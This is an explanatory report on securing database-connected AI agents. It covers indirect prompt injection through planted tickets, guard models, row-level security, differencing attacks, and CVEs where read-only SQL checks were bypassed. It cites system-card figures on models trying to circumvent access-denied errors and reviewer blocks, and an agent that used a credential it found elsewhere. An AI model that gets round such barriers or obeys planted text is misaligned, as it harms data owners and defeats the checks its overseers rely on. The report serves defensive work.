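Databricks resisted hijacking far better than the other systems. Only one of 150 attempts succeeded, compared with 18 of 125 on BigQuery. It also did much better than the prompt restrictions on the Lisbon group's job board. Wang and colleagues attribute Databricks' resistance to strong and persistent policy instructions, and recommend pinning such a policy for the whole session.

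The policy may not be the only reason attacks on Databricks failed. Some may have been stopped by Unity Catalog, the company's permission system, which limited data access in the workspace the researchers used. They could not see inside either commercial service. But BigQuery also ran under restricted roles, so the presence of permissions doesn't by itself explain the gap between the two.

The policy did little to stop attacks that didn't involve forbidden requests. On Databricks, 80% of attempts succeeded when a planted document contradicted the data or was disguised as a newer policy, and a similar share of attempts to trap the agent in long, useless searches succeeded. An agent can use a policy to decide which records to withhold, but not to decide which of two definitions of revenue is correct.

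OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains another test of a prompt rule. OpenAI gave agents workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but always with a safe way to finish. It then added a policy that told the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. These were the rates of unwanted outcomes:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
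|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The rule more than halved the older model's rate but barely changed the newer one's. Astra's rate of improper data disclosure did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). Unlike in the query injection tests, choosing the newer model helped more than adding the rule. The tasks contained traps, but the agent's own misjudgement caused the harm. The July developer lost a live database through the same kind of failure.

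The same system card reports how often models tried to get around barriers such as access-denied errors. The agent in the PocketOS deletion did something similar when it ran into a credential problem and looked for another way in. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barriers in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outside controls that might have blocked the attempts. Still, a company whose agent meets a permission error several times a day can't assume that the model will stop each time.

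### What the system cards measure

OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document describing the model's safety tests, that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in internal tests, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. The tests came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the scores may partly reflect that training.

Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them, uses a benchmark to estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds. For Astra, it used 1,810 indirect injections collected from earlier rounds of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the corresponding figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026.

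| Developer | Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The two companies may have used different versions of the benchmark, so it is safest to compare each company's results with its own earlier ones. Both have improved a great deal. In Anthropic's browser software, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. As recently as December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

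These figures don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the two companies' newest models, and resistance doesn't always improve from one model to the next. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists weaker blocking of prompt injection among the safety regressions in Mythos 5 and its safeguards, even though Mythos 5 did well on Gray Swan's benchmark, so the result depends on the test.

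Google's Gemini 4 illustrates the same difficulty. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* presents a benchmark of attacks on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and calls it the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security vendor with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. If the claim is right, however, a developer who relied on any other benchmark would have seen a perfect score for a model that attackers can manipulate.

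These results apply only partly to database agents. Gray Swan's scenarios cover coding, computer use and tool use, and the attackers' aims include stealing and destroying data. A ticket returned by a SQL tool is much like text returned by any other tool, so a model that does well in these scenarios will probably ignore many tickets that contain open instructions to delete a table. The results are weaker evidence about planted SQL or a false definition in a column comment, because such text doesn't openly conflict with the user's task. The framework also differs, and the DB-GPT tests suggest that this can double the success rate. To know how its own agent behaves, a company has to test it on its own kind of data.

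### A second model as a guard

The Lisbon group placed a guard model between the database and the main model. The framework runs the query and passes the returned rows to the guard, whose only job is to judge whether they seem to contain an attack. If the guard flags the rows, the application stops before the main model reads them.

Pedro and colleagues built three versions and tested them on 60 malicious texts that their hired analysts had written. They compared the three versions with Rebuff, an open-source detector for prompt injection in general.

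| Guard | Detected with GPT-3.5 | Detected with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the rows | 55% | 98% |
| Also sees the user's question | 88% | 95% |
| Also writes down its thoughts before deciding | 100% | 93% |
| Rebuff | 78% | 80% |

Including the user's question helped GPT-3.5 considerably, presumably because an instruction to change an email address stands out more next to a question about job advertisements. GPT-4 did well without the question, and its small decline when the question was included amounts to about three texts. The researchers suspect that Rebuff did worse because its prompt doesn't mention SQL and because it compares incoming text with known attacks, which the other rows in a query result tend to make harder to match.

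The group chose the third version with GPT-3.5 and put a small, fast classifier in front of it. The classifier flags obvious attacks and leaves the rest to the language model. This cut the total checking time by more than half. The researchers then used a language model to expand their collection to 1,120 malicious texts. The guard detected 99.55% of them, missing about five.

It also raised no false alarms on 150 harmless query results that GPT-4 had made up for the test. Zero in 150 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, a support desk with 1,000 questions a day would have about 20 legitimate answers blocked daily. Real tickets are also messier than invented ones, and sometimes include harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as "ignore my last message and cancel the order".

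This guard checks only what comes back from the database. It would not catch a support worker who asks for another region's customers, or an agent that misreads "old tickets". Other guards check the agent's actions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands before they run outside a restricted environment and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. When OpenAI tested what agents do after a command is blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the reviewer in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, nearly always by sending a similar command again, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did neither. A guard for database queries would have the same weakness if the agent could keep rephrasing a rejected query until one version got through.

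### What a small miss rate adds up to

A detection rate of 99.55% sounds close to complete. But the support desk's form is open to anyone, and an attacker can fill it in more than once. If the guard misses each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.0045, the chance grows as follows:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one miss |
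|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45% |
| 10 | 4.4% |
| 50 | 20.2% |
| 100 | 36.3% |
| 154 | 50.1% |
| 500 | 89.5% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% |

An attacker therefore has an even chance of getting one text past the guard after about 154 attempts, which a simple script could submit in minutes. Without a guard, an attack that succeeds 24% of the time, like query injection on BigQuery, is more likely than not to succeed within three attempts. An attacker would need 330 attempts for an even chance at Astra's failure rate of 0.21% on OpenAI's indirect tests.

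A text that gets past the guard works only if the main model follows it. If the main model follows 24% of such texts, and its failures are independent of the guard's, about 0.11% of attempts succeed, and an attacker needs about 640 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. In practice, the two probably fail together more often than independence implies, because text that looks like ordinary business data can get past both.

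The formula leaves out the warning that the guard gives each time it detects an attempt. An attacker who needs 154 attempts will trigger an alert on nearly all of them. The company can block the sender or close the form after the first few, but only if someone reads the alerts. Otherwise, the attacker can keep trying.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of succeeding, regardless of earlier results. It overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps submitting the same ticket, since a guard that has caught a text once will probably catch it again. The danger is greater than the formula suggests if the attacker learns from failure.

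The analysts wrote their test texts to manipulate the chatbot, not to beat the guard, and the machine-generated texts extended that collection. Pedro and colleagues warn that targeted attacks might get around the guard. Wang and colleagues fixed all their attack texts before testing, so their rates also apply to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the results.

The Lisbon group published the guard's code, so a real attacker can install a copy and rewrite a text until it passes, without triggering an alert at the target company. The first ticket they submit might then have a far better chance of succeeding than 0.45%. Once a text works, they can reuse it, and the next attempt is close to certain to succeed, as with the finished attacks on the job board.

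How well a model resists attacks can depend heavily on the type of attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attack in the TicketOracle tests, which used a fixed set of prompts. But in the tests that Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, persistent attackers breached the defences more than half the time, according to VentureBeat. The tests differed in other ways as well, but a buyer who saw only the TicketOracle result would have misjudged how the model fared against persistent attackers.

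Some developers train their defences against an opponent that adapts. Pedro and colleagues mention DataSentinel, a detector trained against attacks that change in response to it, and OpenAI's use of GPT-Red is similar. Such training should make easy rewrites of an attack fail. How well it works against human attackers depends on how closely the artificial opponent resembles them, which is hard to know before they attack.

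### What only a model can judge

The best argument for these defences is that, apart from a person, a language model is the only part of the system that can judge what a text means. When a manager asks for a summary and a planted ticket makes the agent change a customer's email address, the database receives a valid UPDATE from a login that is permitted to send it. A fixed rule can allow or forbid such updates, but managers sometimes want them. To see that this one is wrong, a person or a model has to compare it with the request and recognise that a summary doesn't require changing an address.

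Falsified answers are a stronger reason to use a model as a check, because they need no harmful query. If a planted ticket persuades the agent to report that there were no complaints this week, the only query that ran is the one the manager wanted. Of the four defences the Lisbon group built for LangChain, only the guard model stopped stored text from falsifying an answer. A check also has to interpret meaning to tell whether a series of permitted queries is heading towards something the policy was meant to hide, and whether "clear out" means delete.

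Models were weak at some of these judgements too. When a planted document contradicted the data or the existing policy, the attacker got the answer they wanted in at least 80% of tests on both commercial systems. Better judgement alone might not have helped in many such cases, because an agent that finds two definitions of revenue can't tell from their wording which one the finance department wrote. Wang and colleagues propose that the system record where each piece of evidence came from and how much authority it has, so that the model can judge it by more than how convincing it sounds.

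## Limiting what the agent's database login can do

A database can refuse a query without judging what any text means, because it decides by the rights of the connected login. Least privilege means giving a login only the rights its task needs. The support desk could use six kinds of limit:

| Limit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | Allows reading and refuses every change | The login that answers questions can't close a ticket |
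| Table and column rights | Allow each operation only on listed tables or columns | The agent can read customers' names but not their email addresses |
| View | Presents the result of a stored query as if it were a table | Workers see monthly sales but no single order |
| Row-level security | Tests every row against a rule | North workers see only North tickets |
| Separate copy | Keeps the agent away from the live database | Weekly reports run on last night's copy |
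| Time and cost limits | Stop queries that use too much | The database cancels a query after 30 seconds |

Column rights apply to updates as well as reads. A login that may update only the status column of the tickets table can close a ticket but can't rewrite or delete it.

A separate copy protects the original from changes, but it still exposes the same personal details if it contains them. Supabase therefore lists disguised or anonymised data among the safer options. A copy also needs its own access rules. In *Smart AI Agents and Data Security*, the database blogger way0utwest (2026) warns that an agent may find production data in a less secure system, or an unprotected backup that it can restore.

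### One rule on the tickets table

PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source database, explains how to set up row-level security. The support desk's rule for the North region would look like this:

```
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY north_tickets ON tickets
    TO north_support
    USING (region = 'North');

CREATE POLICY manager_tickets ON tickets
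    TO managers
    USING (true);
```

The first command hides every row from ordinary logins, because PostgreSQL denies access until a policy grants it. The second gives logins in the north_support group access to the North tickets, and the third gives managers access to all tickets. Both groups also need the usual permissions on the table.

Suppose the table holds four tickets:

| Ticket | Region | Status |
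|---|---|---|
| 1 | South | open |
| 2 | North | open |
| 3 | North | closed |
| 4 | South | closed |

A North worker talks the agent into ignoring the regional limit in its prompt, and it sends this query under the worker's login:

```
SELECT id, message FROM tickets WHERE status = 'open';
```

1. The engine confirms that the login may read the tickets table.
2. It tests each row against the policy, before applying the query's own condition. Tickets 2 and 3 pass.
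3. It applies the query's condition to those two, which leaves ticket 2.

The worker sees only ticket 2. If the query had asked for open tickets in the South, the engine would have returned no rows and no error. The rule would have kept the data private, but the model might have wrongly told the worker that the South had no open tickets.

The same policy also applies to changes. A command to close every open ticket would close only ticket 2, and a command to move ticket 2 to the South would fail because the changed row would violate the policy.

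Superusers bypass row policies, and so does a table's owner unless the owner chooses otherwise. An application that connects with the account that created its tables therefore gets no protection by default. Row policies also don't apply to TRUNCATE, which empties a whole table, so the agent's login shouldn't have that right. Error messages can also reveal that a hidden record exists, for example when a worker tries to add a record under a number that another region already uses.

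### Whose rights the database checks

The trace depends on the query arriving under a login that belongs to north_support. With a service account, every request arrives under one login, which belongs to the managers group. PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with OR, so a row is visible if any one of them allows it. The manager policy allows every row, so the North worker's query would also return ticket 1. PostgreSQL still enforces the policy, but it no longer separates one user from another. Chukwudozie (2026), writing on Microsoft's community site, describes the same effect on column masking, which hides sensitive values.

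According to Oracle (2026), companies use such accounts anyway because they usually manage staff in a central identity system and would otherwise have to create a database user for each person and keep the two lists in sync.

The alternative is to pass the user's identity through the agent. In *On-Behalf-Of Database Access for AI Agents*, Tianzhou (2026) describes the standard pattern, in which a service exchanges the user's token, a digital pass, for a new one. The new token still identifies the user but also records who is acting for them. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) applies the pattern to a database:

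1. The user signs in, and the agent forwards the user's token to the MCP server.
2. The server exchanges it for a token that the database accepts, and connects as the user.
3. The database authenticates the user, and its audit log records the user, the statement and the application in between.

If the server logged in with a password or its own identity, the log would name only that account. Passing on the user's identity takes more work to set up and prevents Microsoft's software from reusing cached answers. Microsoft accepts that the server's own login can be enough for simple applications.

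Oracle's version lets the application keep its own database account with only basic rights. According to Oracle's *End-User Security Context*, the application attaches one token for the user and another for itself. The database checks who signed the tokens, whether they are meant for it and whether they have expired. It then replaces the account's rights with the user's for that session.

Google offers a simpler method that filters rows without a separate database login for each user. In an example from Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview*, a view shows checked items only for the customer whose ID the application supplies. Google recommends such views for queries from untrusted sources, including those translated from natural language. The application must take the ID from the user's sign-in, not from anything the model writes. Otherwise, a user could claim to be someone else,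 as on the Lisbon group's job board. The agent's login must also have no direct read access to the underlying tables.

Tianzhou, writing for the database-tool vendor Bytebase, argues that none of the four mainstream database engines supports delegated identity in the way agents need. In PostgreSQL, for example, an application can attach its name to a session, but PostgreSQL doesn't verify the name or use it in its access rules. The Microsoft and Oracle features fill much of this gap, so the objection applies most to databases without an equivalent.

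### Giving the agent an identity too

Passing on the manager's identity gives the agent all of the manager's rights, which is more than a weekly summary requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend treating each agent as a distinct principal, an identity with its own keys and permissions. A company can then limit a session to the rights that the user and the agent have in common:

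*R*(session) = *R*(user) ∩ *R*(agent)

A manager could still delete a customer through the company's ordinary software, but not through the agent. Oracle's product similarly lets a company restrict an agent's access to data without changing an older application's access to the same data.

The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, and special credentials that the system issues only when a high-impact action needs them. The support desk's agent could normally use a read-only login, so text planted in a ticket could not make it change anything in the database when someone asked for a summary. When a manager chooses to close tickets, the application could give the agent a login that lasts a few minutes and can change only the status of those tickets. The manager or the application would have to make the switch, because an attacker could manipulate a model that chose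 its own login.

It also matters when permissions are checked. In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, an agent that sorts support tickets relies on permissions it checked at start-up. An attacker who compromises a connected scheduling tool can therefore use account-management functions that should require a new check for each request.

Standards for agent identity and authorization are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a demonstration project to apply existing identity standards to agents. One of its questions is how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to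 the programme entry for a talk announced for November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The entry describes the project as planned.

### Three routes to an unapproved query

These controls work best against users who try to exceed their own rights. If the database can identify the user behind each query, it can block a North worker's request for the South's customers however it is worded. On the Lisbon job board, a row policy tied to the user's login would have blocked access to other users' records even if the model had been fully manipulated.

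The same controls only limit the damage from indirect injection, because instructions planted in a ticket can make the agent use any right that the manager's session has. If the login is read-only and can't see email addresses, the agent can't change or reveal one. The instructions can still make the agent give a false answer, or leak other data that the manager is allowed to read if the agent has a way to send it out.

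Similarly, if "old tickets" has two meanings and the manager is allowed to close both sets, permissions can't prevent the agent from closing the wrong one. Narrow permissions can make the mistake easier to reverse, though. If the agent can change only a ticket's status, the manager can reopen the wrongly closed tickets, provided the database recorded which ones changed. An agent asked to "clear out the inactive accounts" can be allowed to mark them as closed but not delete them. Permissions don't help with "Who is our top customer?", because both possible queries only read data that the manager is allowed to see.

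None of these limits covers a credential that the agent finds elsewhere, as it did at PocketOS.

### Totals that reveal one person

Permission checks usually consider one query at a time, but a user can combine the answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tax database in which the North region has a single taxpayer. A user who may see totals but not individual records asks for the total tax over all regions, then for the total over all regions except North. With invented figures:

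12,062,500 − 12,000,000 = 62,500

The difference between the two results is exactly what the lone taxpayer paid. Both queries are within the rules, and neither returns an individual record. This is called a differencing attack, and database researchers knew about it long before language models. An agent makes it easier because a user can state a general goal and leave the agent to plan the queries and combine the results. Attempts at this kind of reconstruction succeeded in at most 4% of the researchers' tests on Databricks, 12% on BigQuery and 44% on the open-source agents.

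Wang and colleagues name three kinds of control whose absence the attack exploits.

**Minimum group sizes.** The database refuses any total that covers fewer than, say, ten people. This blocks a direct request for the North's total but not the subtraction, because both totals in the subtraction cover many people. A stricter rule also refuses any total that leaves out fewer than ten people, which blocks the second query above. But suppose the East and West regions have 100 taxpayers each. The total for East and North covers 101 people and leaves out 100, while the total for East alone covers 100 and leaves out 101. Both pass the stricter rule, and their difference reveals the figure for the North's only taxpayer. The database therefore has to compare each query with earlier ones, as well as count the people it covers.

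**Query budgets.** The database limits how many totals a user may request. A simple limit does little, because subtracting one total from another takes only two queries and colleagues can pool their answers. Budgets are more useful when combined with noise.

**Added noise.** The database adds a random amount to each total, large enough to hide one person but small compared with the whole. Differential privacy makes this precise. For any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible answers *S*, the randomised method *M* must satisfy

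Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy because one person's presence changes the answers less. Suppose the database counts at most 100,000 per taxpayer and sets ε to 1. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 141,000, or 1.2% of the total above. The noise in the difference between two such totals has a standard deviation of 200,000, which hides a figure of 62,500 well.

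However, if the database draws new noise each time, a user can repeat both queries 400 times and average the answers, which cuts the standard deviation to 10,000. The database therefore needs a privacy budget, which limits the total ε of its answers. Under the simplest accounting rule, the ε values add up, so 800 answers at ε = 1 total 800, which is almost no protection. The database has to stop answering, or add more noise to each answer, well before the total gets that high.

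Adding noise to query results works for statistics about large groups, but it would make the agent useless for checking one customer's refund. A company would therefore add it only for logins that may see totals but not the records behind them.

Oracle describes another way to provide totals without showing individual records. An application temporarily turns on extra rights, runs a sales summary for a marketing manager who isn't allowed to see individual orders, and turns the rights off again. The application must also control which groups of customers the manager can choose. Otherwise, the manager could again subtract one total from another to find out what one customer spent.

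### Permitted queries that exhaust the database

A query that the agent's login is permitted to run can still make the database unusable for everyone else. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to compare every customer with every similar customer in a table of 30 million. Checking all of the roughly 450 trillion pairs would take more than five days even at a billion pairs a second, and the server may run out of memory first.

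A request that triggers a very large query could be an attack or an honest question from someone who doesn't know the size of the table, but the effect on other users is the same. In tests, the open-source agent LAMBDA had no way to cancel an individual query. A query that combined every row of one 13.8-million-row table with every row of another left the agent unresponsive for 30 minutes.

A time limit on each query keeps it from running too long, if the agent can't remove the limit. PostgreSQL can cancel any statement that runs past a set time, but a session can change that setting for itself, so software outside the model should also be able to cancel the query. Some databases can refuse a query if they estimate that it will use too many resources. These estimates can be badly wrong when a few values are much more common than the rest, so a time limit is still needed.

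Long chains of queries that each use few resources need a different limit. Wang and colleagues describe a request to find every transaction that may need review and to keep refining the search until none is missed. Each round loosens a threshold and adds another table, with no defined stopping point. In another example, a user asks for a defect rate in both SQL and Python and wants the two to match. SQL returns 0 because it divides 37 by 1,000 as whole numbers, while Python returns 0.037, so the agent keeps trying to reconcile them.

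Each query in such a loop may finish in milliseconds, so the company also has to limit the total queries, time and model usage for each request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. Running reports on a separate copy of the database also helps, because a runaway query there doesn't slow the live system. But a fixed limit will stop some legitimate work, such as a year-end report, unless an administrator raises the limit for that work.

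### The price of narrow rights

Every right a company removes also rules out some useful questions. A North worker who suspects a fault affects the whole country can't even count the South's tickets. The company can add a view with national totals, but someone has to foresee the need, build the view and prevent workers from subtracting their own region's figures to work out the other's. Oracle argues that restricting agents to predefined operations limits their usefulness for open-ended analysis. Oracle has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a product that addresses the problem, but Summers and colleagues made much the same objection to fixed commands.

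The rules also take work to maintain. If the desk adds a West region, its workers see no tickets until an administrator writes a policy for them. This exposes no data, but it pressures the administrator to grant broad access quickly. Because PostgreSQL combines policies with OR, one overly broad policy can undo several careful ones. The company could replace the regional policies with a single policy that looks up each worker's region in a staff table. But according to PostgreSQL's documentation, such a lookup can let someone see a newly changed row just after losing access to it, if their query was already waiting for that row.

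Oracle adds that row rules written as custom code can slow queries and are hard to audit. The blogger way0utwest, who considers Microsoft's SQL Server simple to configure, has found that developers and database administrators still regularly get its security wrong. A company should therefore test its rules by logging in as each kind of user and trying queries that ought to fail, including some through the agent.

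## Checking and rewriting each query before it runs

Database rights belong to a login, so they are the same for every query the login sends. Software between the model and the database can check each query separately and refuse it, change it or pass it on. This software follows fixed rules, so unlike a guard model, it always treats the same query the same way.

A full version of this layer works in three stages:

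1. A parser breaks the query into its parts: the type of statement, the tables and columns, the conditions, and any functions it calls.
2. A filter compares those parts with an allowlist, a list of permitted operations, and refuses everything else.
3. A rewriter changes the query so that it touches only data the user may see.

The parser matters because the same word can be a command in one part of a query and a search term in another. If a support worker searches for tickets that contain the word "delete", the query includes that word but deletes nothing. A filter that scanned the raw text for "delete" would refuse the search, while a parser identifies the word as a value to look for.

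On the support desk, the filter could allow everyone to run SELECT statements and managers to run an UPDATE that changes only the status of tickets. Column rights in the database can set the same limit, but the filter can also refuse any UPDATE without a WHERE clause, such as one that would close every ticket in the table. PostgreSQL's column rights can't do this. The filter checks only the form of the query, so it would still allow an UPDATE whose WHERE condition matches every ticket.

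### Narrowing a query to one user's data

Pedro and colleagues give an example of rewriting. A user with the ID number 5 may read only their own email address, but gets the chatbot to write a query for everyone's:

```
SELECT email FROM users;
```

The rewriter has a configuration file that lists the tables with sensitive data and the condition that applies to each. For the users table, the condition is that the row must carry the ID of the person who is logged in. The rewriter therefore replaces the table's name with a smaller query:

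```
SELECT email
FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias;
```

If the table holds users 4, 5 and 6, the inner query leaves only user 5's row. The outer query then picks the email address from that row. The model never receives the other two addresses, so no prompt can make it reveal them.

The condition has to go inside the nested query. Suppose a simpler rewriter added it to the end of the query's own conditions, and the query selected users named Ana or Ben. SQL applies AND before OR, so the database would return anyone named Ana, whatever their ID, and anyone named Ben whose ID is 5. The nested query prevents this by removing other users' rows before the database checks any names.

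The rewritten query can return a different answer from the original, although Pedro and colleagues describe the two as semantically equivalent. If user 5 asks how many people have registered on the site, the rewritten query returns 1, and the model may report that the site has one user. The application should therefore tell the model that its queries return only that user's records.

Row-level security does much the same job inside the database. *Compliance in Databases* (2026), a comparison of ways to enforce data policies, explains that PostgreSQL and Microsoft's SQL Server automatically add the policy's condition to each query. A rewriter outside the database has to find every mention of a protected table itself. It doesn't protect tables that nobody has listed, and it could miss a view that reads the users table under another name.

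An outside rewriter has the advantage of working with a service account, because the application can identify the logged-in user even when the database can't. A developer can also add the rewriter without changing the database. The Lisbon group left database roles out of its own software because an administrator has to set them up in the database rather than in the framework.

### LangShield

LangShield, the group's set of extensions to LangChain, lets a developer's code intervene before the framework builds the prompt, after the model writes a query, and after the database returns rows. At each point, the code receives the text and either stops the request or returns the text, with or without changes.

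The filter and the rewriter work at the second point, and the guard model works at the third. At the first point, LangShield can preload data by copying the user's own records into the prompt before the user asks anything. If the user then asks for their email address, the model can answer without querying the database. Preloading suits small amounts of data, because a longer prompt costs more, takes longer to process and may exceed the model's limit.

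Pedro and colleagues compared the defences with the seven attacks from their job board:

| Attack | Filter | Rewriter | Preloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Stops it | No | No |
| Change records | Stops it | No | No |
| Read out a whole table | No | Stops it | Stops it |
| Change the database despite a ban | Stops it | No | No |
| Read another user's data despite a ban | No | Stops it | Stops it |
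| Stored text falsifies an answer | No | No | No |
| Stored text triggers further queries | Stops it | No | No |

The filter blocks changes to the data, and the rewriter limits what a query can read. Neither prevents the falsified answer, which only the guard model stopped.

The result for the last attack applies only to stored text that makes the agent change data. The test attack changed a user's email address, which a filter that admits only SELECT statements blocks. If stored text made the agent read more data instead, the query would pass the filter. The rewriter would then limit the query to data that the person using the agent may see, but a support desk manager may see everything.

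Preloading also offers less protection than the results in the table suggest. LangShield lets the model decide whether the preloaded data is enough, so a manipulated model can still send a query. A developer can prevent this by also removing the agent's access to the original database table.

The filter took 0.7 milliseconds on average to check a query and the rewriter took 1.87 milliseconds to rewrite one, compared with about 430 milliseconds for the guard model. Pedro and colleagues don't report how many legitimate queries the filter refused or how often rewriting led to a misleading answer. Those problems would probably matter more to users than a few milliseconds of delay.

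Query checking has been called a "complete solution" to two of the attacks, provided that the filter admits only SELECT statements. This assumes that the filter can reliably recognise a SELECT statement and that a SELECT statement can't do any damage. Both assumptions have since failed in released software.

### How pgAdmin's assistant lost its read-only protection

pgAdmin 4, a program for managing PostgreSQL databases, has an AI Assistant that writes and runs queries. Its developers intended these queries only to read data, so pgAdmin ran each one inside a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database handles as a unit, and PostgreSQL refuses to change stored data during a read-only one.

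According to *CVE-2026-12045 Detail*, published by the US National Vulnerability Database in June 2026, pgAdmin sent the model's text to the database even if it contained several statements. The first statement could end the read-only transaction, and the rest would then run without its protection.

An attacker could exploit this through indirect injection, by planting text in a row or a column comment. The damage depended on the pgAdmin user's rights. If the user could change data, so could the attacker. If the user was a superuser or was allowed to run programs through the database, the attacker could run commands on the computer that hosted it.

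In August 2025, Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* had already reported this kind of problem in a similar product, Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, whose read-only restriction could be bypassed. That server was already deprecated, but users were still downloading one package of it 21,000 times a week.

pgAdmin's first fix, in version 9.16, checked the query before it reached the database. The text had to contain exactly one statement, and the statement had to begin with one of six permitted words, such as SELECT or EXPLAIN. pgAdmin kept the read-only transaction as a second barrier, because some statements that begin with a permitted word can still change data. The transaction could stop those changes only as long as the check kept out anything that would end the transaction.

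pgAdmin counted the statements with sqlparse, a separate software library. OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, attributes the July problem to a difference in where sqlparse and PostgreSQL ended certain quoted text. An attacker could therefore write text that sqlparse counted as a single SELECT statement but that PostgreSQL ran as several, one of which ended the transaction. pgAdmin's *Version 9.17* (2026), the notes for the release that fixed this, calls the earlier fix incomplete and credits Kai Aizen with reporting the problem.

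The first proposed version of a new fix no longer relied on sqlparse to count statements. Instead, it set psycopg, the library that connects pgAdmin to the database, to prepare each query, because PostgreSQL accepts only one command in a prepared statement. But psycopg skipped this step if a particular connection setting was blank. pgAdmin leaves that setting blank unless an administrator fills it in, so the fix had no effect on a default installation.

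The final fix sets that option directly on the assistant's connection. PostgreSQL then parses the text itself and rejects it if it contains more than one command. In a test on a live PostgreSQL 18 server, the attack succeeded with the default setting and failed with the new one.

The prepared statement provides only this limit of one command. It can't separate data from instructions here, because the model writes the whole command.

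### What other frameworks allowed

The SQL agent in Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models, originally ran whatever the model wrote without checking it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026). If the agent's login could run programs or use files on the server, an attacker could use planted text to run commands there.

Since version 0.63.0, Langroid by default parses each query, allows only SELECT statements, and refuses any that contain patterns on a blocklist. Developers can switch these checks off for deployments they trust.

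The blocklist searched the query's raw text for the names of dangerous functions, but only in one written form, and PostgreSQL accepts others. NVD's *CVE-2026-54760 Detail* reported in July 2026 that a query could pass both checks and still read files on the server. The allowlist allowed the query because it was a SELECT statement. Version 0.65.1 fixed this.

Neuron, a framework for building agents in the programming language PHP, had a tool that was supposed to be read-only. The tool checked the first word of a query and then searched for forbidden words. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67509 Detail*, published in December 2025, the list of forbidden words left out the options that make MySQL, a widely used database, save the result of a SELECT to a file. An attacker could use them to write a file to the server and, in some configurations, run it as a program. Version 2.8.12 fixed the flaw.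 GitLab's *CVE-2025-67509* (2025) says it affected companies that exposed the agent to untrusted input and gave its login excessive rights.

Even a checker that parses the query can overlook part of it. Postgres MCP Pro, another server for connecting agents to PostgreSQL, has a restricted mode that checks function names. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), version 0.3.0 did not check the names in one clause of the query, so an agent could still call a function that reads files.

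### Reading the query as the database does

A checker is reliable only if it parses a query the same way as the database that runs it. In pgAdmin, the two divided the same text into different statements. In Langroid, they differed in what they treated as a function call. An attacker needs only one such mismatch, and there are many opportunities to find one because each database has its own version of SQL.

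A developer can reduce the risk by using the database's own parser, with the same version and settings as the database. The settings matter because an administrator can change PostgreSQL's default rule for quoted text, which is the rule sqlparse got wrong. The checker must inspect every part of the parsed query, including the functions it calls. An allowlist of functions is safer than a blocklist because it blocks functions nobody thought about, although it also blocks some harmless ones until someone adds them.

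It is even safer to have the database enforce the rule where it can, as pgAdmin eventually did with the one-command limit. Enforcement then doesn't depend on a separate checker interpreting the query the same way the database does.

For other rules, the checker needs to be backed by restricted database permissions. In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced two flaws in its MCP server for PostgreSQL. *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes an incomplete list of forbidden inputs that let an attacker change data through a connection meant to be read-only. *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a way to run commands on the computer hosting the database, even with the MCP server in its default read-only mode.

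AWS released a corrected version, but both notices describe a login with minimal rights as the "strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit on every query. For an agent that only reads, AWS recommends a login that can only connect and read the necessary data, with transactions read-only by default. It treats the blocklist as an additional layer.

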